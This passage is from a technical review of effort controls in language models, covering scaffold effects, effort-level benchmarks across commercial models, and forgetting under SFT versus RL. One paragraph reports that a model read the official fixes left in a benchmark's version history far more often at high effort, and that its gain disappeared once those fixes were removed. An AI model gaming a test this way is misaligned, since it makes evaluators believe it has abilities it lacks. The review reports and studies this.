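DeepSeek's closest test changed the text around the effort signal. It varied the effort level on two programming benchmarks under three agent scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and much of its system prompt), using the same effort line in each scaffold. Output length rose with effort in all six combinations of scaffold and benchmark. Accuracy improved overall, but in most combinations it levelled off or dipped at some middle settings.

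The strength of the control also depended on the scaffold. On DeepSWE, raising the effort level added relatively few tokens under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and far more under DeepSeek's own minimal scaffold. RL training had included both, so the number of tokens the model spends at a given effort level can vary even between scaffolds it was trained on.

### Effort levels in deployed models

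Users of commercial models mostly care whether a higher effort setting solves more of their tasks. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. They used competition maths, GPQA and two agent benchmarks: the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve fixing real software.

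Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. Sometimes the total fell. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high.

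Chance alone could have produced losses like these, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so the losses don't show that more reasoning made those tasks harder. If every task had a 60% chance of success at one reasoning level and 70% at the next, a single run at each level would, on average, show 18% of tasks going from success to failure and 28% going from failure to success. GPT-5.6-sol lost eight tasks, which is 9% of the benchmark.

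The researchers also analysed another benchmark's published results, which had four runs per task and setting. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained seven tasks and lost 12 when the setting was raised from high to extra-high. Chance could still produce such losses with four runs, because a task with a constant 20% chance of success has a 24% chance of being solved at least once at the lower level and never at the higher one. Sun and colleagues say the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

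The effect of effort on cost is clearer. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the average cost by 2.5. Claude Sonnet 5's cost tripled. One would expect this from a control trained through length penalties, which change how much the model writes on average but don't guarantee that it will keep solving any particular task.

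Turning reasoning off reduced the reasoning within each call, but it didn't always save money because the agent sometimes needed more calls. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls to the model with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Those tasks cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort.

Effort also changed behaviour that the setting presumably wasn't meant to control. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment left the official fix in each project's version history. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted network access:

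| Environment | GPT-5.6-sol, low | GPT-5.6-sol, extra-high |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Without access to the fixes | 59.1% | 59.1% |

The gain from effort disappeared, although a test with only 44 tasks could easily have missed a moderate gain. At extra-high effort, the model seems to have searched harder for an existing answer as well as reasoned more.

The study can't compare SFT with RL, because the developers taught their effort controls in different ways and disclosed only some of the details. For example, Inkling learned its effort scale during RL, while DeepSeek-V4 learned by imitating specialist models trained with different length penalties.

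### After more training

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned a control. Teaching it a new subject or tool can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much SFT and RL make a model forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, then retested it on six older benchmarks, including IFEval. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task. With RL, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar new-task scores only with substantial forgetting, which was worst after maths training.

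The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's outputs on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model afterwards. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models it explained 71%.

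RL moves the model less than SFT because it reinforces outputs that the model already writes. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Keeping only the correct outputs leaves A and B in the same ratio, at 86% and 14%. If the demonstrations all show B, SFT moves the model to B every time. The divergence, with $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ swapped as in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, is 0.36 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. They prove that, in a simplified setting, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest such divergence.

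SFT need not cause more forgetting than RL if the demonstrations are close to what the model would have written. In the image experiment, SFT on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

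Other studies also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they give weaker support for divergence as the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and in some cases a larger divergence came with less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the circuits inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that SFT learned the new task faster than RL but disrupted more of the existing circuits.

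These results suggest that a control should survive later RL better than later SFT, but the studies measure general abilities, not a control taught beforehand. In the closest encouraging result, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that RL on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 caused a negligible loss on IFEval, which tests whether models follow written instructions. But such instructions appear throughout training, and a model may more easily lose a control tied to a special token that appeared in only one stage.

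There is also direct evidence that later RL can weaken a control. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct answers with reasoning switched off, its outputs nearly tripled in length. This doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, because RL tends to preserve behaviour that doesn't affect the reward, and here reasoning despite the off switch raised accuracy and therefore the reward. SFT may still weaken the control more, since Liu and Honavar found that at equal accuracy it moved the Qwen models more than twice as far towards their thinking mode as RL did.

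Further RL training can also erase behaviour that RL taught earlier. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models repeatedly learned and unlearned the same prompts, even with a fixed set of training questions. The set of prompts that produce updates changes as the model changes. If a control has a pass-or-fail reward, a setting that the model always obeys produces no updates. Updates from other prompts can then shift the behaviour until failures reappear. L1's reward is less vulnerable to this problem because it also depends on length.

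A direct test of whether a control survives further training would teach the same control to one model by SFT and to another by RL until both followed it equally well. One copy of each model would then go through more SFT, and another copy through more RL, on prompts without the control signal. Measuring adherence and mode separation during this training would show whether the original teaching method affects how well the control lasts when the later training is the same. None of the forgetting studies above includes this comparison.
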